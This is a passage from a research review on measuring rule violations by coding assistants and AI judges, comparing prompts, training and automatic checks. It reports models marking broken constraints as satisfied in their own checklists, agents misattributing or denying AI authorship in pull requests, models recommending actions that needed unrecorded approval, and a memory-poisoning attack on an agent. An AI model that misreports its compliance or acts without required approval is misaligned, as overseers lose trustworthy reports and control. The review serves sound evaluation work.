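Kruthof's study shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of judge. Its tasks were research ideation, not coding. Seven models developed proposals from 38 research briefs with fixed constraints, while a simulated user kept asking for improvements such as more novelty. The models also restated the constraints along the way, in response to separate requests. The last restatements were 97.3% accurate, even though many proposals had departed from the constraints by then, so forgetting can't explain most of the failures.

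Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the same proposals from 0 to 4. Kruthof counted the runs in which a model restated its constraints correctly but got less than full marks for keeping them. The rate ranged from 7.9% for the best model to 93.4% for the worst under Opus, and from 42.1% to 98.7% under GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 did best under both judges, one of which was GPT-5.4 itself. Llama-3.3-70B did worst under Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst under GPT-5.4, although the bottom four models under GPT-5.4 were too close to separate. Under pressure, 84.5% of the scores were 3 or 4, on either side of the cut-off, so a slightly stricter judge could change many verdicts.

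The estimated effect of user pressure was more stable. GPT-5.4 gave scores that averaged about half a point lower than Opus's, but the gap was about the same with and without pressure, so the difference between the two conditions hardly changed. A team comparing two layers may likewise get a usable difference from a judge whose absolute rates are wrong.

Human raters found at least one violation in 30 of 109 runs. When a score of 2 or lower counted as a violation, the judge caught only 5 of those 30 runs and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 79, a sensitivity of 16.7% and a specificity of 97.5%. The judge's violation rate would have been 6.4%, compared with 27.5% for the raters. The models' own reports were even less useful. Their final messages usually included a checklist of constraints, but of the 229 listed constraints that a judge considered stretched or broken, the models marked 223 as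 satisfied and flagged none.

Kruthof also ran a pilot with ten coding briefs, but it was too small to show whether the effect of pressure carries over to code. One model already fell short in 19 of 20 coding runs without any pressure.

### When a layer changes the detector's errors

The same correction works for every set of layers being compared only if the detector is equally accurate on each. Preference training could easily break this condition. Suppose the true violation rate is 20% both before and after training, but the model now writes its violations in less familiar forms, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The observed rate drops from 22% to 16%. Correcting both rates with the old sensitivity gives 20% and 12.9%, so training appears to have removed more than a third of the violations. The risk of this error is greater if the same detector also chose the training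 pairs or enforced the rule while the assistant worked.

Li found this kind of change in judges of coding agents. The more issues an agent solved, the more of its failed patches the judges accepted, even among failed patches for the same issues. The judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the less capable half. After one change of settings, the success rate based on tests fell by 0.4 points, with an interval that included zero, while the rates based on two of the judges rose by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

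Li also tried correcting each new version's score with error rates measured on the previous version, and the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why sharing a correction between versions can add so much error. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so any mismatch between the versions is also divided by J. For Li's judges, J was roughly 0.2 to 0.4, which multiplies a mismatch by 2.5 to 5.

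Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can rank the worse model higher. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, where one was truly 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's raw verdicts put that model 12.7 points behind. Applying the same error rates to both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide.

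Changing the prompt might also affect a detector's accuracy. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist and scored how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. Across 288 responses, the automatic scorer looked accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.916. But its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 cases) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another, although Crayton's tests couldn't rule out that the true rates were equal. A larger check on 300 matched pairs of responses gave clearer evidence. The scorer measured a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, while a second language model, used as the reference, measured 2.3. No human labelled any of the responses, so the study shows that the scorers disagreed more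 firmly than it shows which one was right.

### Labelling a sample in every arm

To correct for detection errors, people can label a random sample from each arm without knowing which arm each case came from. The sample has to include cases the detector didn't flag, because any violations it missed are among them. A sample of difficult cases helps find failures but gives the wrong error rates. In Crayton's study, the same scorer's F1 was 0.669 on a sample weighted towards hard cases.

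Missed violations are rare when the true rate is low. At a true rate of 1%, the detector in the table misses about one violation in every 940 unflagged cases, so a labeled sample of a few hundred unflagged cases will usually contain none. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random samples with known selection probabilities. For example, a team could label every flagged case and a random fifth of the unflagged cases, then count each violation found in that fifth five times.

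If people label a simple random sample from each arm, a team doesn't need to estimate the detector's sensitivity and specificity. It can use prediction-powered inference, which takes the detector's rate for the whole arm and adds the human rate minus the detector's rate in the sample. If the detector flags 8% of all chances in the arm, and in the sample it flags 8.5% where people find 3.5%, the estimate is 8 + (3.5 − 8.5) = 3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method gives tighter intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased when the labelled cases have a different true rate from the rest. This is a serious problem when reusing old labels, but it doesn't apply to a fresh random sample from the same arm.

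The detector may add little to the human labels. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, adding the judges' verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. By their formula, the detector in the table wouldn't be accurate enough either. At a true rate of 3.5%, its corrected estimate would have about twice the variance of a direct estimate from the same number of human labels on randomly chosen cases, even with unlimited detector verdicts.

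## How can the effect of one layer be separated from the others?

To measure a layer's effect, an evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without it and hold everything else fixed. A low violation rate alone doesn't show that any layer worked, because the agent might have followed the rules anyway. For a written rule, the run without the rule gives the baseline violation rate.

### Rules that agents keep by default

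Huang and colleagues designed Harness-IF to distinguish following a rule from complying with it by coincidence. Each of its 60 coding tasks runs over several turns and includes 25 to 35 rules, spread across every place where an agent reads instructions except the harness's default text. Twelve models each did every task three times, which gave 37,616 verdicts on 256 rules.

Huang and colleagues observed the defaults by rerunning tasks without the rule on nine models. They used these runs to label a rule if at least five models behaved alike, which happened for 287 of the 642 rules in the benchmark's wider library. The models' usual behaviour already matched 106 of these rules and went against 170.

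The models' accuracy was 66.1% to 78.6% on rules that opposed a default and 72.1% to 85.9% on all rules, with each model scoring 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on the opposing rules. This gap understates the difference between opposing rules and the others, because opposing rules supply just over half of the verdicts in the overall figure. The average violation rate was 28% on opposing rules and about 16% on the others.

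Harness-IF doesn't show how many violations the written rules prevented, because it doesn't report how often models broke each rule when they hadn't been told about it. It publishes only a label for each rule, and a rule that five of the nine models broke gets the same label as one that all nine broke. Only 44% of the labels for opposing rules are based on runs in which the rule was withheld. Another 47% are based on earlier human-reviewed labels, and 9% on labels whose source can no longer be traced.

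A language model took part in 86.8% of the benchmark's verdict rows. When Huang and colleagues replaced that judge, GPT-5.2, with Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample, the two agreed on 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts, with a kappa of 0.163. The gap between all rules and opposing rules also appears in the verdicts that came from programs alone, where it averaged 13.1 points and was positive for all 12 models. The ranking of the models is much less reliable. No two adjacent models differ significantly, and a model's accuracy on a given task varied by an average of 15.6 points over the three rounds, more than the 13.7 points between the best and worst models.

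Even when a rule is left out of the prompt, an agent can pick up the same behavior from the repository. A pnpm lockfile, for example, gives an agent a reason to use pnpm whatever the prompt contains. In one Harness-IF run, an agent copied the language and formatting of the surrounding files into its reply, although a rule required another language. A baseline rate therefore depends on both the model and the repository, so a team can't use one from a benchmark.

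The opposite problem occurs when a team supplies a rule but the agent never reads it. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, agents without extra steering committed 248 violations, and in 242 of those cases had never opened the policy. Such runs are close to a baseline in which the agent has no policy. Comparing runs by whether the team supplied the policy file avoids a bias that can arise from comparing them by whether the agent opened it, since an agent may open the file mainly on tasks where it would have been careful anyway. However, the result then combines how often agents read the rules with how well they follow them.

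### How strong defaults affect a ban

The share of violations that a rule prevents probably depends on how strongly the model leans the other way. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this for bans on single words. The study used general text, not code, and one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its 2,500 prompts each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first computed P, the probability that the model would give that word unprompted, then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers per prompt. The 40,000 answers fit this curve:

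violation probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P))

The curve gives a violation rate of about 6% at P = 0.1 and 39% at P = 0.9. The ban therefore removes about 4 percentage points when the model would seldom have used the word without it, and about 51 points when the model nearly always would have. The bans that prevented the most violations also had the most remaining violations, so a team that measured only the latter would mistake its most effective rules for failures.

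The curve describes averages well, but P accounts for little of the variation between individual answers (a pseudo-R² of 0.165, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The instruction sometimes made the banned word more likely. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer still contained the word, and in 13% of those where the model complied. Many coding rules also name what they forbid, such as "never use npm", but Rana's experiment can't show whether they follow a similar curve.

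### Comparing places to put a rule

A raw comparison between layers can mislead because the rules may differ along with their locations. In Harness-IF, models kept 83.1% of the rules in tool descriptions, 79.1% in project files, 78.6% in skill descriptions, 73.6% in system prompts and 54.5% in the user's request. The last figure doesn't establish that the user's request is the worst place for a rule, because every scored rule there opposed a default, while the other places also had rules that did not.

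Huang and colleagues handled this better in a separate pilot with 916 runs, nine older models and four pairs of contradictory instructions. Each run put the two instructions of a pair in different locations, and half of the runs swapped them, so that a preference for one instruction couldn't be mistaken for the influence of its location. System prompts, project files and user requests tied for the most influence, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. If models simply obeyed whatever came last in the prompt, user requests would have had more influence than any other location.

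Only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order. Huang and colleagues ran all the tests in one arrangement before starting the other, so the measured difference between arrangements would include any change in the hosted models over that time. Alternating between arrangements would have prevented this, and the same precaution makes sense when comparing layers.

The pilot measured which instruction agents follow when instructions conflict, not how often they follow a rule that nothing contradicts. Skill descriptions ranked last in the pilot, yet models followed 78.6% of the rules placed there in the main study.

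### Running every combination

Suppose a team tests a prompt with rules and a round of preference training. In this invented example, the violation rate is 60% with neither, 30% with the prompt alone, 25% with training alone and 20% with both. The prompt lowers the rate by 30 percentage points if the team adds it first, but by only 5 if the model is already trained. Training lowers it by 35 points if added first and by 10 if added second. The total reduction is 40 points in either order, but the amount attributed to each layer depends on which one the team adds first.

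Averaging over the orders gives each layer a single figure, 17.5 points for the prompt and 22.5 for training. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The layers' values always add up to the total reduction, so they suit a report that has to divide the credit, but they are a poor guide to most decisions. A team that already has the trained model and is deciding whether to keep maintaining the prompt needs the 5-point figure, and a team that can't afford training needs the 30-point one.

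With examples as a third layer there are eight combinations, and a full factorial design runs the same tasks under all of them. The table extends the invented case:

| Added to the prompt (invented figures) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 25% |
| Rules | 30% | 20% |
| Examples | 45% | 22% |
| Rules and examples | 24% | 18% |

A team that adds one layer at a time, in the usual order, sees only 60%, 30%, 24% and 18%. It would credit training with the last 6 points, although training alone cuts the rate from 60% to 25%. The eight cells show how much each layer's apparent worth depends on its place in the order:

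| Layer | Points removed if added first | If added last | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 30 | 4 | 15.7 |
| Examples | 15 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Training | 35 | 6 | 19.2 |

The full design needs only one training run, because the team gives the original and trained models the same four prompts, making eight cells. If every cell uses the same tasks, the team can use paired tests, which compare results task by task. A team that can't run all eight cells could run five: no layers, all three layers, and all three minus each one in turn. This shows what the team would lose by dropping any single layer, but not what each layer can do alone.

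The design has to specify whether the training examples included the rules in their prompts. A model trained with the rules in its prompts may learn to follow them when the prompt includes them, while one trained without them may learn to follow them by default. These two kinds of training are different layers and could produce very different violation rates in the empty-prompt condition.

### Other things that change along with a layer

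Adding a layer often changes more than the evaluator intended. In TellOnce, the step that added a checker also narrowed the selection of rules, so comparing results before and after that step can't show how much of the difference came from the checker.

Training changes a model in ways unrelated to the rule, and a control can help separate these changes from the effect on the rule. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a study of small agents, trained adapters (small sets of added weights) on recorded runs, and trained another with the same recipe after shuffling the model's outputs between runs. On new tasks, the shuffled version scored 0.227 below the untrained model, so the benefit of the real adapters came from the content of the runs, not from training itself. A shuffled control is harsh because it teaches the model to give mismatched answers. For a coding rule, a fairer control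 might use the same number of preference pairs, of the same length, in which the two responses differ in something other than the rule.

Automatic checks also give a model extra attempts when it has to repair its answer, so some of the improvement may come from trying again. Kadam (2026) tested this in *Beyond Passing Tests* by comparing techniques meant to improve code quality, such as prompting, repair loops and fine-tuning, with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a ranking program keeps the best. Of 66 published techniques run on Gemma 4 31B, 51 did better on their own target than a single answer. Only one clearly beat best-of-n, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse than it.

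These results suggest that an evaluator should give the version without the check as many attempts as the version with it. They don't show that prompts or repair loops fail to reduce rule violations, because they concern maintainability, speed and security, and because best-of-n with a ranking program is itself a kind of automatic check. In a related comparison, Kadam found that a loop that returned a code analyser's warnings to the model beat best-of-n only on the number of warnings, while a judge rated the loop's code lower for every model.

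### When multiplying the leftovers fails

The effects of a prompt and of training, measured separately, may not predict their combined effect. In the invented two-layer case, the assistant breaks the rule in 60% of chances with neither layer, 30% with the prompt alone, 25% with training alone, and 20% with both. The prompt therefore leaves half of the violations and training leaves 42%. Multiplying these predicts that both together will leave 21% of the violations, or a rate of 12.5%, which is well below the actual 20%. Subtracting both reductions, 30 and 35 points, from 60% gives an impossible rate of −5%.

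Multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose two layers each let through 20% of violations. If failures of one have no connection with failures of the other, 4% of violations get past both. If the same cases defeat both layers, the figure is 20%, and the second layer adds nothing. Between these extremes,

share that gets past both = 0.04 + 0.16r

where r is the correlation between the two layers' failures. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 8.8%, more than double the figure for independent layers.

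The layers' failures can be correlated simply because some cases are harder than others, even if the layers don't affect each other. For example, 80% of violations might be easy to prevent, with each layer missing 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard, with each layer missing 80%. Each layer would then miss 20% of violations overall. But even if the layers acted independently on every case, 13% of violations would get past both, and nearly all of these would be hard ones.

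There is some evidence that rule violations work this way. In Harness-IF, rules that were hard for one model tended to be hard for others, with an average correlation of 0.62 between two models' success rates on individual rules. Different models aren't the same as different layers, but if most models break a rule, more than one layer will probably fail to enforce it.

### Points, ratios and odds

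Whether two layers overlap can depend on how the evaluator measures an effect. In this invented case, the same prompt goes to an original model and to a trained one:

| Effect of the prompt (invented figures) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in violation rate | 40% to 20% | 10% to 5% |
| Difference in points | 20 | 5 |
| Ratio of violation rates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of odds | 0.38 | 0.47 |
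| Change in log-odds | −0.98 | −0.75 |

In percentage points, the prompt reduces violations four times as much in the original model as in the trained one, so training seems to prevent most of the violations that the prompt would otherwise prevent. By ratio, the prompt halves violations in both models, so the effects of the prompt and training don't overlap on this measure. In odds, the number of rules broken divided by the number kept, the result falls between the other two.

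A layer's effect can be measured in percentage points, as a ratio, or as a change in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Points convert easily into work saved, since a drop of 20 points means 20 fewer violations per 100 chances, but a layer can't remove 20 points from a rate of 10%. Ratios avoid that problem, but they depend on which outcome the evaluator counts. For example, the prompt halves violations in both models, but it multiplies the share of rules kept by 1.33 in one and by 1.06 in the other. Curves like Rana's use log-odds because the change is the same size whether one counts rules kept or rules broken, and it can't push a rate below 0% or above 100%.

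Odds ratios, however, are easy to misread as ratios of success rates. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that more elaborate system prompts multiplied the odds of correct code by up to 5.38. If a model started at 80% correct, that would raise it to about 96%, or about 1.2 times as many correct programs.

Odds ratios can also mislead when a team pools rules with different baselines. Suppose a layer divides the odds of a violation by nine on every rule, and half the rules start with a violation rate of 90% and half with 10%. The first rate falls to 50% and the second to about 1%. The pooled rate falls from 50% to about 26%, so the pooled odds fall by a factor of only about three, even though the odds for each rule fell by a factor of nine.

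In the earlier case with rates of 60%, 30%, 25% and 20%, the prompt does less for the trained model on every scale. It multiplies the violation rate by 0.5 without training and by 0.8 with it, and the corresponding odds ratios are 0.29 and 0.75. A claim of overlap is safer when it holds on every scale. Readers can check this if a study publishes the violation rate in each cell.

### When a layer helps one model and harms another

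The same prompt text can have opposite effects on two models. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) found this in *SOCpilot*, a study of incident response (containing and repairing security breaches) rather than coding. They gave two models 200 real incidents from a financial company's security team and asked for a list of recommended actions. In one condition, the prompt also stated the policy rules, one line per rule. A program then marked a list as a violation if it included an action that needed approval and the incident record showed no approval.

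| Model | Plans with a violation, no policy text | With policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Averaged over the two models, the policy text raised violations from 45% to 67%, but this average doesn't represent either model. Reruns gave rates of 87.0% to 87.5%, so the jump to 87% is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

The conditions with and without policy text both included a catalogue that showed which actions needed approval, so the comparison measures the effect of restating a requirement that the models could already see. The plan format may also have affected the results. A plan was a bare list of actions, apparently with no place to request approval, so a model could comply only by leaving out any action that needed approval. Most violations were recommendations to restore a machine, and a policy line about restoring machines might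 have prompted some of them, much as naming a banned word sometimes made Rana's model more likely to use it. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Results for coding are also mixed, though less dramatic. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reviews earlier work on asking models for secure code. One study of five models and four programming languages found that such prompts changed the kinds of weaknesses in the code but didn't significantly reduce the total number of weaknesses. In another, a general reminder about security helped only the reasoning models. A team that changes models should therefore measure its prompt's effect again.

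### A layer with nothing left to stop

An evaluator can learn nothing about a layer that is never triggered. Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, tested three defences for an agent's long-term memory, again outside coding. The attack planted false passages in the memory to mislead the agent on 100 questions. Saidi added the defences one at a time and counted how often the five passages retrieved for a question included a planted one.

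| Defences in place | Questions with a planted passage retrieved | Correct answers under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 100 | 40% |
| Stored warning labels | 0 of 100 | 65% |
| Labels and a check of each query | 0 of 100 | 71% |
| Labels, query check and withholding of suspect text | 0 of 100 | 69% |

The labels stopped every planted passage, so the last defence had nothing to withhold and Saidi gives no estimate of its effectiveness. The paper does call the query check a "measured null", meaning that it ran and changed nothing. The term seems a little generous, because no check could have improved on zero planted passages. Either defence might work well alone, but Saidi would have had to run each without the labels to find out.

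In the last column, accuracy rose from 65% to 71% when Saidi added the query check, but the prompts were byte-identical in both conditions and the increase came from variation between runs. A team that looked only at the scores could easily have attributed it to the new layer.

Coding teams will have the same problem when they add an automatic check after a good prompt and a trained model. If those layers leave 2 violations in 500 chances, the team has only two violations on which to test the check. It can get more by running the check on output from the original model without a prompt. Those violations will probably be more ordinary than the ones that remain after training, so the test may overstate how well the check would work in use.

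### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test written rules and preference training, separately and together, on the same set of coding rules. The closest studies use a different kind of training or measure something else.

Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) come closest in subject with *SecPI*. They wrote a detailed prompt that tells a model to list possible security weaknesses before it writes code, and used this prompt with another model, DeepSeek R1, to generate about 1,300 answers. They then trained models on those answers with the prompt removed, so that the models would reason about security unasked. This is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good answers, rather than preference training.

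On the benchmark CWEval, the model QwQ 32B wrote code that was both correct and secure 48.2% of the time before training and 62.2% after, with no security prompt in either case. The untrained model with the detailed prompt came within 1.5 points of the trained one, so training and the prompt each had almost the same effect when used alone. The main comparison doesn't include the trained model with the prompt, so it can't show whether the two effects overlap. They may overlap almost completely, because the training was designed to reproduce the prompt's effect.

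*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* does test all four combinations of two layers, though it measures task scores and not rule violations. It compares the original harness with an improved one, each with and without an adapter trained on runs from the improved harness. For the larger of two models, training raised the score on new tasks by 0.131 in the original harness but only 0.007 in the improved one, so either layer alone achieved nearly as much as both together. For the smaller model, training added 0.126 and 0.082, so most of its gain remained in the improved harness. How much two layers overlap can therefore depend on the model.

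The study of system prompts tests each level of prompt detail with and without examples, but it measures whether the code works and doesn't train any models. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) studies two kinds of training in sequence. After supervised fine-tuning, its models wrote secure code 84.2% to 90.3% of the time. Adding direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, changed the range to 84.7% to 91.2%, though one model fell from 88.9% to 88.3%. These figures show the effect of preference training as a second step, and would be a poor estimate of its effect on a model that hadn't already learned from good answers.

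## How many violations remain after written rules and examples in the prompt?

In recent tests, coding assistants broke rules written in the prompt anywhere from almost never to almost always. The rate depends heavily on the model and on whether the rule conflicts with the model's default behavior, and a change in wording shifted one model's rate by 54 percentage points. There is much less evidence on few-shot examples. They made code somewhat shorter in one experiment, but two security tests found no clear benefit.

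A written rule can fail in three ways:

- It never reaches the model, perhaps because it is in a file that the agent doesn't open.
- The model has the rule in its context and doesn't follow it.
- The model follows the rule in part, for instance by adding a required comment to four of the five functions it changed.

Moving a rule into a file that the harness always loads helps only if the rule wasn't reaching the model before. Most published violation rates combine all three failures, so a team can't use them to judge whether the move would help.

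### Rules that never reach the model

Many open-source projects now have rules about AI-written contributions, often in a contributing guide or pull-request template that harnesses don't load automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* tested whether agents find and follow them. Its 106 tasks are real issues from 49 projects, and each task tests one rule. The rule might ban AI contributions, or it might require contributors to disclose AI use, complete certain checks before submitting, or leave a step such as opening the pull request to a human. Four agents worked on the issues and prepared pull requests: GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode.

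Agents opened the policy file in only 12 of the 347 runs without a reminder, so almost any result, good or bad, would have come from a run in which the file wasn't opened. Of the 248 violations in these runs, 242 came from agents that hadn't opened the file. This is weak evidence that unread rules cause the violations.

Giving the agent the rule and measuring how compliance changes is more informative. In another condition, the researchers quoted the project's exact rule in AGENTS.md and made sure every harness loaded the file. The table shows compliance without the quotation and then with it.

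| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | 23% → 20% | 17% → 60% | 40% → 77% | 37% → 77% |
| Run the required checks | 54% → 46% | 4% → 8% | 92% → 92% | 42% → 42% |
| Refuse where AI work is banned | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Each percentage comes from 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little. Across the four agents combined, the violation rate for disclosure fell from 71% to 42%. A good part of the missing disclosures therefore happened because the rule didn't reach the agent, but many violations remained even with the rule's exact text loaded, and DeepSeek didn't improve at all.

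Quoting the rule made no difference to whether agents ran the required checks. GPT-5.5 already ran them by default in 92% of cases, and GPT-5.3-Codex hardly ever ran them with or without the quote. The paper's abstract lists rule quotes as helping with verification, but its table doesn't support this. A message after the run that named the broken rule and asked for a fix did help. GPT-5.3-Codex then ran the checks in 27 of 27 cases, so it was able to comply, but a line in a file didn't get it to do so.

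A vaguer, one-sentence reminder that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's policy raised disclosure from 17% to 31% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 40% to 60% for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for the other two models. With this reminder, the agent still has to find the policy, and most of the recorded policy reads happened only after the later message named the violated rule. Supplying the rules as a local file had a similarly modest effect in SWE-CC.

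Quoting a project's ban on AI work in the prompt had little effect. Across the four agents, 3 of 116 runs ended in a refusal, all of them by GPT-5.5. The abstract's claim that agents never refused under any condition is therefore a little too strong. This rule is unusually hard to follow, because the user has asked for a fix and the agent can comply only by not delivering one. The measure is also strict. A run counted as compliant only if the agent said it was declining because of the project's policy. Local commits with a pull-request description counted as a submission, though an agent might reasonably think it was preparing work for a human who would decide whether to submit it.

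Subtracting the compliance rate from 100% overstates the violation rate for bans. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without any contribution because it hadn't solved the task, and the study counts these as neither compliant nor in violation. The zeros are also uncertain, since 0 refusals in 30 runs is consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%.

### One rule in four wordings

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested a rule that the harness did load. They added one line to the end of a project rule file, asking the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function it added or modified. Agents would almost never write this comment without the rule, so the baseline violation rate must be close to 100%, and any compliance can be credited to the rule.

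They wrote the rule in four ways:

- a direct instruction to add the comment
- the same instruction with a reason, that an audit system uses the marker to find functions touched by agents
- a conditional: if you add or modify a function, add the comment
- a prohibition: never add or modify a function without the comment

Four pairs of harness and model did 86 tasks from 10 repositories, three times with each wording. Claude Code ran the two Claude models, and qwen-code ran the two open-weight models. The table converts the paper's compliance rates to violation rates.

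| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22.0% | 28.4% | 93.3% | 98.7% |
| With a reason | 22.8% | 50.6% | 79.6% | 99.2% |
| Conditional | 35.8% | 64.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Prohibition | 29.3% | 82.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

Opus 5 followed the rule in 64.2% to 78.0% of sessions, Sonnet 5 in 17.3% to 71.6%, and the open-weight models in under 21% with every wording. Even in the best case, the agent broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions, although following it required no extra effort and conflicted with nothing in the task.

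All four models complied less often with the conditional wording than with the direct one, and the difference was significant for three of them. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent must first notice that the condition applies, which gives it another chance to overlook the rule. Other effects varied by model. Giving a reason didn't change compliance for Opus, lowered it by 22 points for Sonnet, and raised it from 6.7% to 20.4% for gpt-oss. A team that tuned its rule file on one agent could easily lower compliance for a colleague who uses another.

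This table doesn't support general conclusions about style. It covers only one rule, with one text for each wording, so a gap may come from the particular sentence. The prohibition is a roundabout way of requiring something, and a plain ban such as "never use npm" might do much better. The tasks also come from only ten repositories, so the results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. I expect a weaker conclusion to hold up, that wording can matter a great deal for some models. An earlier study that used the same comment found no effect from the length of the file or the position of the rule in it.

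The open-weight models' near-total failure to follow the rule is also hard to interpret. These models ran only in qwen-code, and each harness puts the rule file into the prompt in its own way, so the failure could come from the models, the harness or the combination.

### Rules followed in part

A session in the wording study counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment. Suppose an agent changes five functions per session and includes the comment on each with 95% probability, independently. All five will have the comment in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of sessions. An agent that ignores the rule completely in 22% of sessions and follows it perfectly in the rest would score 78%. Opus 5's result with the direct wording is consistent with either pattern, although the first agent omits the comment from about 5% of functions and the second from about 22%. The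 paper reports only session rates, so it can't show which pattern is closer to Opus 5's behavior.

Partial compliance was also common with the disclosure rules. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes disclosed that an AI had written the code but signed the work as Claude. Some runs ticked a box in the pull-request template stating that no AI had been involved. The researchers counted all of these as violations, but a program that only checked for a disclosure would have passed the ones that named the wrong AI.

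The same study was more lenient about checks. It counted an agent as compliant if the agent ran any one of the required checks, even if that check failed. Researchers decide for each study, and sometimes for each rule, whether partial compliance counts as compliance. This decision can change the violation rate a lot when most failures are partial.

### Rules that go against a habit

Rules that stop a model from writing what it usually would are often much harder to enforce than rules that only add something unfamiliar, like the `# @tracked` comment. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models coding tasks with six written constraints each. Models never broke the constraints on the language, the output format or the allowed dependencies, and they broke one on the architecture in 0.4% of cases. Two front-end tasks accounted for 36 of the 47 failures. One required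 CSS Modules, which keep a component's styling in a separate file, and models wrote the styles inline in 17 of 21 attempts. The other banned inline styles, and models used them in 19 of 21.

The published counts imply roughly 1,500 chances to break a rule, so the overall violation rate was only about 3%. However, two rules were broken 81% and 90% of the time, even though the prompt stated them plainly. A team with such a result would gain little from rewriting its whole rule file and should probably enforce those two rules by some means beyond the prompt.

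### Asking for secure code

Many teams rely on a request for secure code, which is broader than a rule in the sense used here, and several studies have measured its effect. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran 50 prompts for security-sensitive code on five models, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told the model to apply security best practices and guard against integer overflow. They used their own detection tool to check the code for vulnerabilities.

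| Model | Vulnerable, ordinary prompt | Vulnerable, security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| Mean | 64.8% | 60.8% |

These are older models, and each percentage comes from 50 programs, so 2 points is a single program. The mean fell by 4 points. With 250 programs in each condition, and treating the two sets as unpaired, the standard error of the difference is

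√(0.648 × 0.352 ÷ 250 + 0.608 × 0.392 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 4.5. A paired analysis, which compares the two results for each prompt, might narrow it. On the other hand, five models answering the same 50 prompts are not really 250 independent tests, which would widen it.

Blain and Noiseux conclude that vulnerabilities are "baked into" how models generate code, and that security instructions are insufficient. By their tool's measure, about 61% of programs were still vulnerable, which supports the second claim. But the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect from the instructions, because a reduction of a tenth of the programs is well within the interval.

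The 61% also depends on the detector. Two widely used analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6% of the programs from the ordinary prompt, while the paper's own tool flagged 64.8%. That tool looks for inputs that would trigger a fault, and for memory allocation it lets the requested size be any 32-bit number. It can therefore flag a function that would never receive a size that triggers the fault in practice. However, Semgrep and Bandit missed nearly all of the faults that the tool could prove under those assumptions.

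In a further test, the models reviewed 89 of their own programs with proven flaws and called 70 of them vulnerable. This suggests that they often write weaknesses they can recognize, and that the problem is more a failure to follow the rule than to understand it. But the review set apparently contained no secure programs, so the test can't show how often the models would wrongly call one vulnerable.

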